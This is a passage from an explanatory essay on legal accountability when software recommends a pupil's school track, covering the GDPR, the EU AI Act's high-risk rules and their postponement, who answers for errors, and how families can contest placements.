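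A high rate of agreement between teachers and the system doesn't prove that the forecast determined the result, because the teachers might have reached the same conclusions without it. A school could show that they did if its teachers recorded their recommendations before seeing the system's, which is another practical reason to use the system as a second opinion.

An override is much harder to defend, because the school can't claim that its teachers reached the same conclusion. The school would need one of the exceptions. Consent is doubtful if parents fear that refusing will lose their child a place. A parliament could authorise the system by law, but that law would have to include safeguards. The preamble to the GDPR says that automated decisions of this kind should not concern children, although a preamble isn't binding by itself.

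### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds rules for the systems themselves. Its list of high-risk uses, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes assigning people to educational institutions and assessing the appropriate level of education for someone. A system that recommends Sam's track closely fits the second description. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* explains that these uses are high-risk because such systems can determine the course of a person's education and career, and may repeat past discrimination.

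Keeping a teacher involved does not take a system out of the high-risk category. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, the system's intended purpose decides whether it is high-risk. The Act exempts some systems that do only minor or preparatory work, but not if they profile people, which means using personal data to assess them. The Commission gives the example of a tool that matches people to apprenticeships using their school records, certificates and aptitude tests. This counts as profiling, so the exemption doesn't apply, and the same would probably be true of a tool that matched Sam to a track.

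The Act may not cover every formula, because its definition of AI leaves out software that only applies rules written by people. The Act would probably not cover a fixed cut-off on the Dutch test. An equation like those at the New York colleges is harder to classify, because a computer calculates its weights from past records.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024 and published in full by the Portuguese law firm VdA, requires developers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, watch for signs that they are relying too much on the outputs, and disregard or reverse an output in any case. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. A high-risk system whose recommendations overseers could not override would therefore not comply.

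The Act guarantees that someone can step in, but that person doesn't have to be the child's teacher or know the child. A district could let the system override Sam's teacher as long as an official in the district office could reverse the result. That official would probably never have met Sam and might have 2,000 placements to review. At ten minutes each, that would take 333 hours, or more than eight weeks of full-time work.

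Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation if a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that made the decision must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. For Sam's family, that organisation would be the school or the district, even if a company had built the system.

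The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties on high-risk systems. For education, they were due to apply from 2 August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. Systems that reached the market earlier get more time:

| System | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| New to the market on or after 2 December 2027 | Immediately |
| On the market earlier, but its design later changes significantly | When the design changes |
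| On the market earlier, design unchanged, intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |
| On the market earlier, design unchanged, not intended for public authorities | No fixed date |

A company can even keep selling an older model to new customers after December 2027 if the design stays the same. It therefore matters what counts as a significant change. Wisconsin trained new models every year, and it isn't obvious whether new weights in the same type of model would count as a new design. The amendments did not postpone Article 86, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so families may not be able to rely on it before December 2027 either.

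The same amendments make it easier to check for bias. Under strict conditions, schools that use high-risk systems may process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to find bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. The amendments don't require schools to run these checks.

### When everyone points to somebody else

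Suppose Sam starts in the lower track because the system recommended it, and a year later it is obvious Sam should have started in the higher one. The teacher followed the recommendation. The school bought a product that the ministry had approved. The company used the records and the cut-off it was given. The ministry says placement is up to schools. All four accounts could be true even though Sam is in the wrong track.

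Who can explain the mistake depends on what caused it:

| What went wrong | Who can explain it | Who can prevent a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Sam's file contained another pupil's test score. | The school | The school |
| The past records came from schools that marked more generously. | The company | The company |
| The cut-off was too high. | Whoever set it, perhaps the ministry | The same people |
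| The teacher knew Sam had been ill but had no way to report it. | The teacher | The school or the ministry |

Sam's family can't be expected to work out the cause before getting help. It makes sense for the school or district to answer to the family first, because it can review the placement and move Sam. It can then ask the company to correct the system or pay for the damage. IDEA already works roughly this way, since the school authorities must send the notice and defend the placement no matter who made the software. The SCHUFA ruling is useful when only the company knows how it calculated the number.

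The school's contract with the company should give the school access to the data and the main reasons behind each recommendation, and require the company to send someone who can answer questions at an appeal. Otherwise, a head teacher could be legally responsible for a decision and unable to explain it.

Teachers should be responsible only for what they had the power to change. If a recommendation is binding, it is unfair to blame Sam's teacher for it. If teachers can make exceptions, they share responsibility, but schools may hold them to an uneven standard. If a teacher makes 20 exceptions and is right about 12, the families of the other eight can trace the mistake to that teacher, while few people will notice the 12 children the teacher helped. A teacher who accepts every recommendation can always blame the system. Teachers who see this have a good reason to stop making exceptions, so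 a default they are officially allowed to override may become almost binding.

The mistake is hard to repair because Sam can't get the year back. The school could move Sam up and pay for tutoring, or let Sam start the higher track a year late. It should also look for other pupils with the same problem. No list exists of the pupils a tired teacher misjudged, but if a placement system made the error, the school can correct it, rerun last year's records and list every child whose recommendation changes, much as researchers recalculated the faulty scores in Allegheny County.

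### Whether a teacher's judgement is easier to contest

People who favour placement systems can fairly reply that families have never found it easy to contest a teacher's judgement. A teacher who says that Sam is "not ready" may have no written evidence, and may not know how much Sam's untidy handwriting influenced the recommendation. If parents ask for reasons, the teacher may give ones thought of afterwards. Confident parents who know how schools work will probably get further than others.

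In some ways the law gives families more protection against software than against teachers. Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 86 of the AI Act do not apply when a teacher places a child too low without using a computer. A family could therefore have a right to an explanation of an accurate forecast but no similar right when a teacher acts on a bad feeling about their child.

A simple formula can also be easier to challenge. Amira's foster parents could object to the 15 points that the formula subtracts for foster care and ask the school to recalculate the forecast without them, which would raise it from 40 to 55 per cent. If a teacher had made the same assumption about foster children without saying so, Amira's foster parents might never have found out. This advantage disappears if the company keeps the formula secret. It is also weaker with a chatbot, which can give a convincing reason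 that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

An appeal also needs somebody with the authority to change the placement when the analysis missed an important fact, for instance that Sam's marks fell because Sam spent the spring looking after a sick brother. Students in England had no workable appeal of this kind against their calculated exam grades in 2020.

The objection is a good argument for better procedures, whether a person or an AI system makes the recommendation. In US special education, schools must give written reasons and consider alternatives even when no computer is involved. A school could offer Sam's family similar protections without waiting for a new law. It could write down the reasons for every placement, name a person to answer questions, and have someone who did not make the decision review any complaint within a few weeks. If 200 pupils change schools each year,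 one family in ten complains and each review takes two hours, the reviews would take about 40 hours of staff time a year.
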